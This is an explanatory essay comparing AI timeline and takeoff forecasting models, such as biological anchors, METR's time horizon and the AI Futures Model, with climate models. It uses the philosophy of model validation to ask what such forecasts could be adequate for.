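# AI timeline and takeoff models compared with validated climate models

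## What climate models and AI forecasting models compute

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere and ocean that solves physical equations on a three-dimensional grid. The full-scale kind is called a general circulation model. Governments use climate models to estimate how much the world will warm under different scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws on them heavily. A much smaller group of researchers models when artificial intelligence will match people at most intellectual work and how fast it would improve after that. Both groups want to inform people who must decide before the outcome is known, but the calculations in their models have little in common.

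### How a general circulation model works

A climate model first divides the atmosphere into boxes. *Climate Change*, Kelley's explainer for lawyers, says they are typically 100 to 200 kilometres on a side, in 20 to 40 layers. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so the atmosphere takes roughly 250,000 to 2 million boxes. The ocean has its own grid. Each box holds a single value for every quantity in the model, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, as if conditions were the same throughout the box.

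Conservation laws then govern how those values change:

- **Momentum.** Air accelerates when a force acts on it, chiefly a difference in pressure, and the Earth's rotation bends its path. This is Newton's second law in the form that physicists use for fluids, the Navier–Stokes equations.
- **Mass.** Air that leaves one box has to turn up in another.
- **Energy.** Any change in a box's heat needs a source, such as sunlight, infrared radiation, air flowing in from next door, or vapour condensing.
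- **Water.** What evaporates from the sea must stay in the air as vapour, condense into cloud or fall. A result from thermodynamics, the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, fixes how much vapour air can hold at a given temperature.

The program calculates radiation separately. For each column of boxes, it works out how much sunlight passes down through the air, how much clouds, ice and ground reflect, and how much infrared radiation each layer of air absorbs and emits. With more carbon dioxide, the air absorbs more of the infrared radiation rising from below, and less energy escapes to space until the planet has warmed. Modellers change the concentration of a gas, and the program computes the resulting temperature from the equations without being given a warming trend.

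The program then advances in short time steps. In each step, it computes the flows into and out of every box, passes the results to neighbouring boxes and updates all the values, which become the starting point for the next step. Kelley notes that a century takes 876,000 steps at one step an hour. Separate software called a coupler exchanges heat and water between the models of atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. These calculations require a supercomputer, which limits how small modellers can make the boxes. Halving the boxes' width quadruples their number and usually requires a shorter time step as well.

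Many processes are too small for the grid to show. A single cumulus cloud, for instance, may be a kilometre across. Modellers represent such clouds with a formula that takes the average humidity, temperature and vertical motion of a grid box and returns, for example, how much of the box cloud covers and how much sunlight that cloud reflects. This is called parameterisation. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of its 2021 assessment, lists clouds, turbulence and convection (the rising of warm, moist air) among the processes that need it. The chapter also finds that a model's performance depends as much on its formulation and parameterisations as on its grid resolution. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes model building as a series of approximations in which modellers start from physical laws, simplify them for large scales, convert them to a grid, and then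 add parameterisations for the processes the grid misses.

The stand-ins contain numbers that theory and observation only narrow to a range, such as how readily cloud droplets turn into rain. Modellers tune the model by choosing values within that range. They first set the values for each component, then adjust them once the components are combined until the simulated climate matches chosen observations. In the latest generation of models, the most important target is the balance between the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere.

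Reproducing twentieth-century warming does not count in favour of a climate model that was adjusted to reproduce it. According to the IPCC, 23 of 29 modelling groups report that they do not tune to the observed warming trend, and 25 do not tune to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes. The amount of warming is therefore a result of most models rather than an input, though for the few others, agreement with past warming may be weaker evidence.

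### Climate without weather

Weather forecasting is an initial-value problem, meaning that a forecast's accuracy depends on how well the forecaster knows the atmosphere today. Weather is chaotic, so two simulations that begin with almost identical winds diverge within weeks, until they have little in common beyond the season. No model can therefore forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 3 June 2060. Climate prediction depends instead on boundary conditions, which are outside constraints on the weather such as sunlight and the concentration of greenhouse gases (Bordoni, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *The futures of climate modeling*).

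In January, forecasters can predict that July in Paris will be warmer because the sun will be higher, even though they can't predict the temperature on a particular July day. Extra carbon dioxide also changes the energy budget that shapes the weather, but more slowly and by less than the change of seasons does.

A climate model can estimate the statistics of future weather. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021), the glossary of the same assessment, defines climate as the statistical description of quantities such as temperature, rain and wind, classically over 30 years. A modeller runs the simulation through 2060, ignores the dates of individual storms, averages the temperatures and counts how often heat or rain passes some threshold. Repeating the run from slightly different starting conditions shows how much of the result is due to chance. Chance can strongly affect the results for a single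 region, which is one reason global averages are more reliable than local ones.

A weather service learns within days whether its forecast was right. Bordoni and colleagues point out that climate predictions cannot be checked in real time, so the field has traditionally improved them through better theory and better representation of physical processes. People who forecast AI a decade ahead cannot check their predictions in real time either, and they have less theory to rely on.

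### Doubled carbon dioxide, worked by hand

The most important number in the subject does not need a supercomputer, at least in rough form. In the 2021 assessment Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, use a one-line energy budget for the planet:

ΔN = ΔF + α ΔT

Here ΔF is the forcing, an externally imposed change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. ΔT is the warming of the air at the surface. The feedback parameter α is the change in the energy balance per degree of warming, and it is negative if a warmer planet sheds more energy. ΔN is the remaining imbalance. Once the planet has finished adjusting, ΔN is zero, so the warming is the forcing divided by the size of α.

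Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre. Suppose first that the planet warms uniformly and nothing else changes. It then radiates more because it is hotter, an effect called the Planck response. We can estimate its size from the law that a body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At the Earth's average of 288 kelvin (15 °C), each extra degree adds about 5.4 watts per square metre at the surface. The greenhouse effect keeps about 40 per cent of that from escaping to space, which leaves about 3.3. More careful calculations give 3.22. Dividing 3.93 by 3.22 gives a warming of 1.2 °C.

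But warming also changes other things. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Snow and ice retreat, exposing darker ground and sea. Clouds rise, spread or thin. Each of these changes is a feedback, a consequence of warming that amplifies or reduces it. The table gives Forster and colleagues' assessed values for each process. The last column divides the forcing by the running total, so each row includes all the rows above it.

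| Process | Central value (W/m² per °C) | Very likely range | Warming from doubled CO₂ so far (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Water vapour, with the change of temperature with height | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Reflection from snow, ice and ground | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 |

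The sum comes to 3.4 °C, but the published best estimate is 3 °C because Forster and colleagues combined the sum with other evidence: the warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates both colder and warmer than today's, and relationships across models between something observable now and the eventual response. The combined evidence gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely (90 per cent) range of 2 to 5 °C.

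The physics at the top of the table is settled. The forcing is known to within about 12 per cent, and the Planck response more precisely. Theory, models and satellite data all support the water-vapour feedback. The satellite data give 1.85 for the vapour alone, and the models average 1.77. Forster and colleagues call it virtually certain that the feedbacks together amplify the basic response and that climate sensitivity exceeds 1.5 °C.

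Clouds are the main uncertainty. If all the other rows are held at their central values, moving the cloud term from one end of its range to the other changes the estimated warming from 2.3 °C to 6.1 °C. This range is lopsided because amplifying feedbacks shrink the divisor in the calculation, and when the divisor is already small, shrinking it a little more raises the result a lot. Models disagree about clouds partly because of their parameterisations. Since the previous assessment, in 2013, researchers have cut the uncertainty in the cloud term by about half, and the other lines of evidence help to constrain the high values, but Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C.

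The 3 °C is the warming after the planet has had centuries to adjust. If carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year, it would double in 70 years, but the best estimate of the warming by then is 1.8 °C, because the ocean takes up heat slowly. Modellers calculate α from the output of a general circulation model rather than entering it as an input. They typically quadruple the carbon dioxide in a simulation abruptly, run it for 150 years, and plot the remaining energy imbalance against the warming. The one-line budget summarises what the large model does and provides a way to check it against other evidence.

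### Three kinds of AI model

AI forecasting has no counterpart to the conservation of energy, and the nearest thing it has to a physical quantity is computation. Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations this takes the training computation, or "compute". Algorithmic progress is the development of methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a developer uses ten times as many operations and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations from how many chips were used and how long they ran. Researchers infer the efficiency of the methods from performance because they can't measure it directly.

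A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One family of models estimates how much computation the human brain performs, or how much it would take to train something like it, and then when developers will have that much. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used this reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which measured computation in effective compute, arrived at a median of 2050. Another family extrapolates test results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The model extends the upward trend to the point where AI could take over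 all of an AI company's coding, adjusting for factors such as slower growth in computing power and AI's own help with research. Running the model many times with different settings gives a spread of dates.

Takeoff models estimate how fast AI improves once it does much of the research that improves AI. Better AI does more research, which yields better AI, and the modeller has to estimate how strong this loop is. The loop weakens as ideas get harder to find, because each further gain takes more effort. It strengthens as the AI's research taste improves, meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from results. If this improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from being able to replace all human AI researchers to being far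 better than the best people at nearly everything in months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The loop has the same general form as a climate feedback, but forecasters have no equivalent of the Planck response, a damping term whose size climate modellers can derive from a physical law.

A narrative scenario forecast is a story about how companies, governments and AI systems might act, year by year or month by month. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A quantitative model may inform such a story, as one did for *AI 2027*, but isn't required. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, has described an earlier narrative, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as almost entirely intuition. Unlike a curve of probabilities, a story can show how events would affect one another, such as how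 a government might respond to one company's lead. But every added event lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, which matters if someone treats it as a forecast.

### Prediction, projection and scenario

Climate scientists try to distinguish predictions, projections and scenarios. The IPCC's glossary defines a prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, for example over a season or a decade. A projection is the simulated response to a scenario, which is an assumed course of emissions and land use. Scenarios rest on social and technological assumptions that may or may not come true. People build them to explore consequences and need not think any of them likely. If a climate model shows 3 °C of warming by some date under high emissions, that result is conditional on those emissions and doesn't indicate whether they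 will happen.

Timeline models mostly lack this separation. A single model includes the growth in chip spending, the pace of algorithmic progress and the resulting AI ability, and it outputs a probability for each date, which is a prediction. A user can turn this into a projection by fixing the inputs, and the AI Futures Project offers its model on a website where readers can change the settings. Takeoff models are closer to projections because they assume that AI can already do the coding. Narratives are scenarios, even when their titles include a year.

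If the world emits less than a scenario assumed, a climate scientist can rerun the model with the actual emissions and check whether its physics was right. When a timeline model predicts the wrong date, the error may be in the forecast of computing power, the forecast of algorithmic progress, or the guess about how much of either the milestone needs. Unless the forecaster recorded each part separately, it may be impossible to tell which was wrong.

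The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data, and it calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Between April and December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, mainly because it had improved the model and less because of new evidence about AI. Climate models contain guesses too, above all about clouds, and those guesses still leave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. But tuning cannot override the conservation laws they are built on, and several early projections have since proved close to recorded temperatures.

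## What it means to validate a predictive model

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that the word "validated" is misleading, though people often apply it to a climate model whose projection from decades ago turns out close to the recorded temperatures. In the paper's terms, verifying a model means showing that it is true, while validating it should mean showing only that it has no detectable flaws and does not contradict itself. Agencies used the word to mean much more; the US Department of Energy, for instance, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for nuclear waste, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The paper argues that nobody can establish this for a model of a natural system, and that a good match with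 observations confirms such a model only in part.

### Why a match with the data is not proof

A proof works in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Natural systems are open, so factors that a model leaves out can change the outcome. Oreskes and colleagues imagine someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The statement was sincere but incomplete. A groundwater model is also incomplete, because it depends on rock properties that geologists have sampled in only a few places. If its forecast fails, the fault may lie in the main idea or in any of the supporting assumptions, and often there is no simple way to tell which. An AI timeline model is at least as vulnerable to outside factors. A recession or a shortage of electricity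 could delay the milestone even if the model had the relation between computation and ability exactly right.

Success is also hard to interpret, because different models can produce the same output. Before geologists accepted plate tectonics, the similar animals of Africa and South America were evidence for continental drift, but land bridges explained them equally well. Two errors in one model can also cancel out, making the model appear correct.

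An invented example shows how much this can matter for AI. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled four times in 28 months. One forecaster fits a curve in which every doubling takes seven months, and another fits a curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The curves match at the start and end of the 28 months and never differ by more than about 16 per cent in between, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. If the milestone is ten more doublings away, the steady curve reaches it in another 70 months and the accelerating curve in another 35.

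Concluding that a model is true because it reproduces the past, as a true model would, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who stays home whenever it rains may also stay home on a dry day, so finding them there does not prove that it is raining. Observations can still make a model more probable, especially when they are numerous and varied, but Oreskes and colleagues argue that such confirmation is always a matter of degree.

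They are especially wary of models adjusted to match the data, a match they call "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. *Climate models, calibration, and confirmation* (2013) defends a more lenient view. It argues on Bayesian grounds that the same data can properly be used both to tune a model and to confirm it, and that where strong claims of confirmation fail, this double use is not the reason. The dispute matters less for climate models than it might, since most modelling groups do not tune to the observed warming trend. It matters more for a timeline model that extends a trend, because the model takes its slope from the same scores it then matches.

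### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks that "confirming the model" is also a mistake. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argues that a match with observations may instead confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Modellers know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. For instance, mountains in a climate model can be kilometres lower than the real ones. If a good match were taken to confirm the whole model, users might trust other results that depend on its false assumptions.

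Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives two definitions, here for a model M and a purpose P:

- M is adequate for P in a particular instance I exactly when "using M in instance I results in the achievement of purpose P".
- M is adequate for P in a type of use C exactly when, in instances of that type, "purpose P is very likely to be achieved".

A model can meet the instance definition by luck. If a timeline model gives 2031 and the milestone arrives in 2031, the model was adequate for naming the year on that occasion, even if the same method would usually be wrong. The definition for a type of use requires reliability. In Parker's example, a model of storm surges (the rise in sea level near a hurricane) is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure in their usual conditions, are very likely to be right about whether the water will pass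 a dangerous level within 48 hours. The required likelihood depends partly on how important the purpose is. Parker also defines fitness, which comes in degrees. A model is fitter if it is adequate for a more ambitious version of the same goal, such as dating a milestone to within two years instead of ten.

On this view, a model has to suit its user, the method of use and the circumstances as well as the thing it represents. Very accurate equations may be too complex for the user to find the explanation in them. A simplification that is harmless with one method of estimating today's weather may amplify the errors of another. Researchers who modelled water policy for the Rhine delta needed a model that was reasonably accurate on floods and droughts, but also fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme.

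Parker describes several ways to test whether a model is adequate for its purpose. Sometimes the design alone is enough to tell. A climate model whose ocean has no internal currents cannot show how currents will change, however well it matches past temperatures. Evaluators can also test components separately, though an error in one component may not matter if another reliably offsets it. The most direct test is to use the model repeatedly for its intended purpose and count the successes. Where that is impossible, evaluators can try it on a similar problem, though greater differences between the two problems make the result less informative. For example, people who want to know how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor can test their model on other materials elsewhere, but success over flat ground is weak evidence if the reactor stands among hills.

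More detail does not guarantee a better result on any of these tests, as Morrison and Harvard caution about climate models that inform policy. Adding a factor to a model of AI timelines or takeoff may also require another guess.

### Varied evidence, and a doubt about it

Parker's 2009 paper was a reply to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who thinks climate models deserve more credit than they usually get. In the first half of Lloyd and Parker (2009), *Confirmation and Climate Models*, Lloyd argues that several different successes together support a model more than any one of them does. A model that simulates one variable accurately often fails on another, so a second success is new information. One of Lloyd's examples is the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Simulations matched the observed change in its height, and modellers could not have tuned their models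 to match it because they don't use that change in developing them.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence for a model when the tests are independent. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound model is three times as likely as an unsound one to match surface temperatures. A match raises the probability that the model is sound to 75 per cent. If the same ratio holds for an independent test against the tropopause, a second match raises it to 90 per cent. But if every model that passes the temperature test also passes the tropopause test, the second match adds nothing. AI forecasters have a similar problem when they compare a forecasting model with results from several coding tests, because a better AI system tends to score higher on all of them.

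Lloyd also counts evidence for a model's parts. Physicists have measured how water and air absorb light, and field programmes have collected observations to support the formulas for clouds. This evidence would count even if nobody had compared the model's final output with the climate. In an AI model, an estimate of the number of chips can have this kind of support, but a guess about how research taste will improve has much less.

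In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Joel Katzav (2025) doubts that anyone can reliably use such successes to justify confidence in a new prediction. To know what a past success implies for an uncertain prediction, we need to know how the relevant processes are connected, and our main tool for quantifying those connections is the model we are trying to assess. Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century, but only when given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how much this flaw distorted the predictions, and the models' success with twentieth-century temperatures did not help provide one.

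Katzav concludes that climate models should typically be used to identify possibilities, some more remote than others, rather than to assign probabilities, and that Parker's standard requires more than evaluators can usually establish. Parker replies that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose for which a model can be adequate. This makes their positions closer than they look. Katzav's argument is strong for the Atlantic currents but weaker for global warming from doubled carbon dioxide, where evidence from ancient climates and the planet's energy budget provides some check from outside the large models. Takeoff models have no comparable check, since nobody has yet observed the whole process they describe.

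### Weather-like and climate-like tasks

How far a forecaster can overcome these difficulties depends on how often forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish weather-like tasks from climate-like ones. A weather service that issues a forecast every six hours for five years can check the same system against about 7,300 outcomes. Forecasting the price of oil is also a weather-like task. A climate-like task may have only one outcome, or the relevant models may have changed by the time the question comes up again. Thompson and Smith's examples include how the euro would respond if Greece left it, and the hottest day of 2099 in an Oxford college quadrangle.

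"Escape from Model-land" uses "model-land" to mean an imaginary world in which the model is perfect, so that if 30 per cent of its runs end in some event, the event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. In a weather-like task, forecasters can check the model's probabilities against reality by testing its predictions repeatedly on new cases, which also shows them where the model stops being useful. For example, a detailed weather forecast for a date a year away contains less information than the record of past temperatures for that time of year. In a climate-like task, forecasters have to rely on expert judgment, taking into account how well the model simulates the past and stating its limitations explicitly. The IPCC did this in 2013, when it gave only about a two-thirds chance that the temperature in 2100 would fall within the range containing 90 per cent of model results.

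Forecasts about AI come in both kinds. Forecasting the best score on a particular test three months from now is close to forecasting the weather, because developers release models often and there are many tests, so forecasters can check many predictions. But a test can become useless once the best systems get nearly everything right. A forecast of the time horizon a year ahead is harder to classify. The answer arrives soon, but a forecaster gets only one a year, and training methods may change in that time.

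A forecast of when AI will take over all of a company's coding is hard to validate for the same reasons as a climate projection, even if the answer comes in five years instead of seventy. The event will happen only once, if it happens, and the models will change before the outcome is known. Forecasts of takeoff speed are even harder to validate because there are no past takeoffs to test a model against. *AI 2027* combines forecasts like these with claims that readers can check as the months pass, such as those about revenue or test results. If those claims prove accurate, that is only indirect evidence about the later chapters, in which AI does most of the research. AI forecasts may also affect what they forecast, for instance by persuading investors to buy more chips.

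### One timeline model, four purposes

Suppose a research group runs a timeline model 10,000 times with different settings. AI takes over all of an AI company's coding by the end of 2032 in half of the runs, and by the end of 2028 in a tenth of them. Whether the model is adequate for a government adviser depends on what the adviser wants to use it for.

If the adviser only wants to know whether arrival by 2028 is possible, one sound run with arrival by then is enough. To test the model, we check whether these early runs conflict with what we know. The model fails if they all require more chips than factories can make by 2028. It passes if some require only growth rates that the industry has already sustained, and experts can't name an obstacle that the model leaves out. This is roughly Katzav's standard, and a careful timeline model can meet it.

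A research funder might instead use the model to rank uncertainties and decide what to measure first. The modeller changes one input at a time across its plausible range and records how far the median date moves. Suppose that varying the growth of computing power moves the date by two years, and varying the level of ability needed to replace programmers moves it by eight. The funder should then study the level of ability first, if the ranking holds under other reasonable ranges and a different model structure. Oreskes and colleagues consider such "what if" exploration one of the best uses of models. The ranking can still mislead, because it omits any factor the modeller left out.

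Validating a model for giving a median date is much more demanding. The group would first have to state how close counts as success, perhaps within two years. It would then need a record of forecasts made by the same method for comparable milestones, with the dates fixed in advance, and evidence that the method beats a simple rule such as extending a straight line. About half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates. But five results would tell us little, because even if the medians were perfect and the milestones independent, four or more of the five would fall on the same side 37.5 per cent of the time. Real AI milestones are not independent, since one burst of progress can bring several forward together.

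No timeline model has a long record of this kind, and revisions give some reason to doubt these models' accuracy. The AI Futures Project's 2025 revision moved its median date for the milestone by about three to five years. The old and new medians cannot both be within a year of the true date, so at least one version of the model was not accurate enough to date the milestone to within a year.

Suppose a legislature wants safety rules in force before the milestone and uses the model to set a deadline. If it picks the median, 2032, the rules will have a 50 per cent chance of coming too late even if the model is perfect. If it will accept only a 10 per cent chance, the deadline must be the end of 2028, a date that depends entirely on the earliest tenth of the runs. To justify that date, the group would have to show that events its method gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.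 This takes many forecasts. If such events really happened one time in five, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in twenty forecasts, which would look acceptable.

Parker's other conditions also matter here. Legislators may mistake the median for a safe date, and companies may rush to release systems before the deadline. Regulators would also need a way to tell from outside the companies that AI had taken over the coding. The legislature could avoid part of the problem by tying the rules to a measured ability instead of a date. It would then need the model only to estimate roughly how soon to prepare, and the evidence for that use is better.

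### Can any model be adequate for something?

The standard can seem to let modellers excuse a wrong date by saying that they only meant to explore possibilities. Oreskes and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 1994. Researchers working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case complying with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. A hydrologist had suggested replacing a criterion that no model could meet with a more plausible one that was still acceptable, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable.

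Parker's own advice seems to encourage this. If it is unclear whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she recommends considering a less demanding one. In her section of *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker, 2020), she applies this to climate models, which may be adequate for producing plausible projections even if nobody can show that they are adequate for projections of a stated accuracy.

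Parker does not answer the charge of excuse-making directly, but her account contains most of a reply. Evaluators must decide what the model is for, and what would count as achieving that purpose, before they judge it. The claim that the model is adequate can then turn out to be false, as it does for the ocean without currents. Success at an easier purpose also does not count as success at a harder one. If a group stops trying to date a milestone and tries only to show that it is possible, it has to give up its claim about the date. Sometimes evaluators will be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for any purpose they care about. Parker attributes this to the state of our knowledge rather than to a fault in the standard.

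This reply works only if modellers set their criteria in advance. Engineers sometimes specify before a test that a component's results must stay within, for example, 5 per cent of the observed values. An AI forecaster could similarly publish a model's intended use and the results that would count as failure. That would make it hard to change the purpose after a bad forecast, but it would not settle Oreskes and colleagues' question of who decides how much error is acceptable when the model informs a law.

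## Theory behind timeline forecasts based on computing power

Timeline models based on computing power assume that training with enough effective compute will produce AI that reaches a given milestone. To predict when, forecasters need to know how much effective compute the milestone requires, how much developers have now, and how fast that amount is growing. Outsiders can estimate how much hardware developers have, but no theory gives the amount of compute required, so forecasters have had to find other ways to estimate it.

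### Biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It uses biology to estimate how much computing power such AI would require.

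Cotra started from the computation that a human brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague, had estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and had allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as the central estimate for the brain and 10¹⁶ for an AI system of similar ability, guessing that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's.

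Training such a system takes far more computation than running it for a second, but it is hard to estimate how much more. Cotra considered six estimates, called anchors, and weighted each by roughly the probability that it is right. The amounts below are approximate and based on 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What training is assumed to need | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
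| Neural network, short | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per training example | 10³¹ to 10³⁴ | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and very long examples | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | Brain-sized network, hours to days per example | 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Brain-sized network, weeks to years per example | 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ | 15% |
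| Evolution | What all animals' brains have performed since neurons first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations is 10¹⁵ operations per second multiplied by 32 years, or about a billion seconds. OpenAI had already used about a third of that to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which was not transformative, so the low weight makes sense. The three neural-network anchors extrapolate from existing methods, in which a bigger network needs more examples. They differ in how long the system must work on an example before its trainers can tell whether it did well, which could range from a moment for predicting the next word to years for running a company.

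The weights add up to 90 per cent because, according to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low. The evolution anchor's computing requirement is a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) times the lifetime anchor's. By comparison, the very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2 to 5 °C, covers a factor of 2.5.

Cotra then estimated how much computation developers could afford each year. She assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that better methods halve the amount required every two to three years, up to a limit. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until it approaches 1 per cent of US output. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the weighted range of requirements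 that lies below the amount developers can buy.

A rough calculation shows where the median of 2050 comes from. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and by 2050, after twelve doublings, it buys 4 × 10²⁰. One per cent of US output might by then be $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10³² operations. If methods are a thousand times more efficient, that is equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2020. When the anchors' weights are added up, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, the total passes half in the medium row, which contains 2 × 10³⁵.

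The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgment. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the anchors themselves, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is weak evidence of the amount the other needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's date "no longer seems plausible", but credits the report with predicting that scale would drive progress.

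### How an error in the requirement moves the date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is:

years = log₁₀(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a milestone requires 10,000 times the present effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The milestone is then four years away. Because growth is exponential, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the estimated requirement moves the date by only three years, so the wait could be one year or seven.

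The same error moves the forecast date further when growth is slower. At threefold growth a year, the wait is 8.4 years, and an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by 6.3 years. In Cotra's model, spending grows much more slowly once it nears its ceiling, so most further growth in effective compute comes from cheaper chips and better methods. Effective compute then grows by only about 1.8 times a year, and the same error moves the date by about 12 years. The formula also assumes steady growth, but growth would not stay steady if AI began to speed up the research that drives it.

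The growth rate is also uncertain, mainly because of uncertainty about algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, pairing each year's methods with each year's data, and compared them on fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, compared with the four- to eightfold rise implied by Cotra's assumption.

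Even that comparison uses a single number to convert better methods into equivalent computing power, but the conversion may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new network design has the same effect as multiplying computation by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's runs stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, so their result could understate how much the same methods would help a large developer.

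### METR's time horizon

Extrapolating the time horizon avoids having to estimate how many operations are required. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths METR's researchers had to estimate.

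Each AI then tried every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the AI's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression inside is zero and the probability of success is 50 per cent. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, and an AI may finish a two-hour task in minutes. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length,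 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate. The doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024 alone, and about 70 days on a separate set of coding tasks. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, including METR's horizon, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length before answering. By November, press accounts of METR's chart gave a doubling time of four months.

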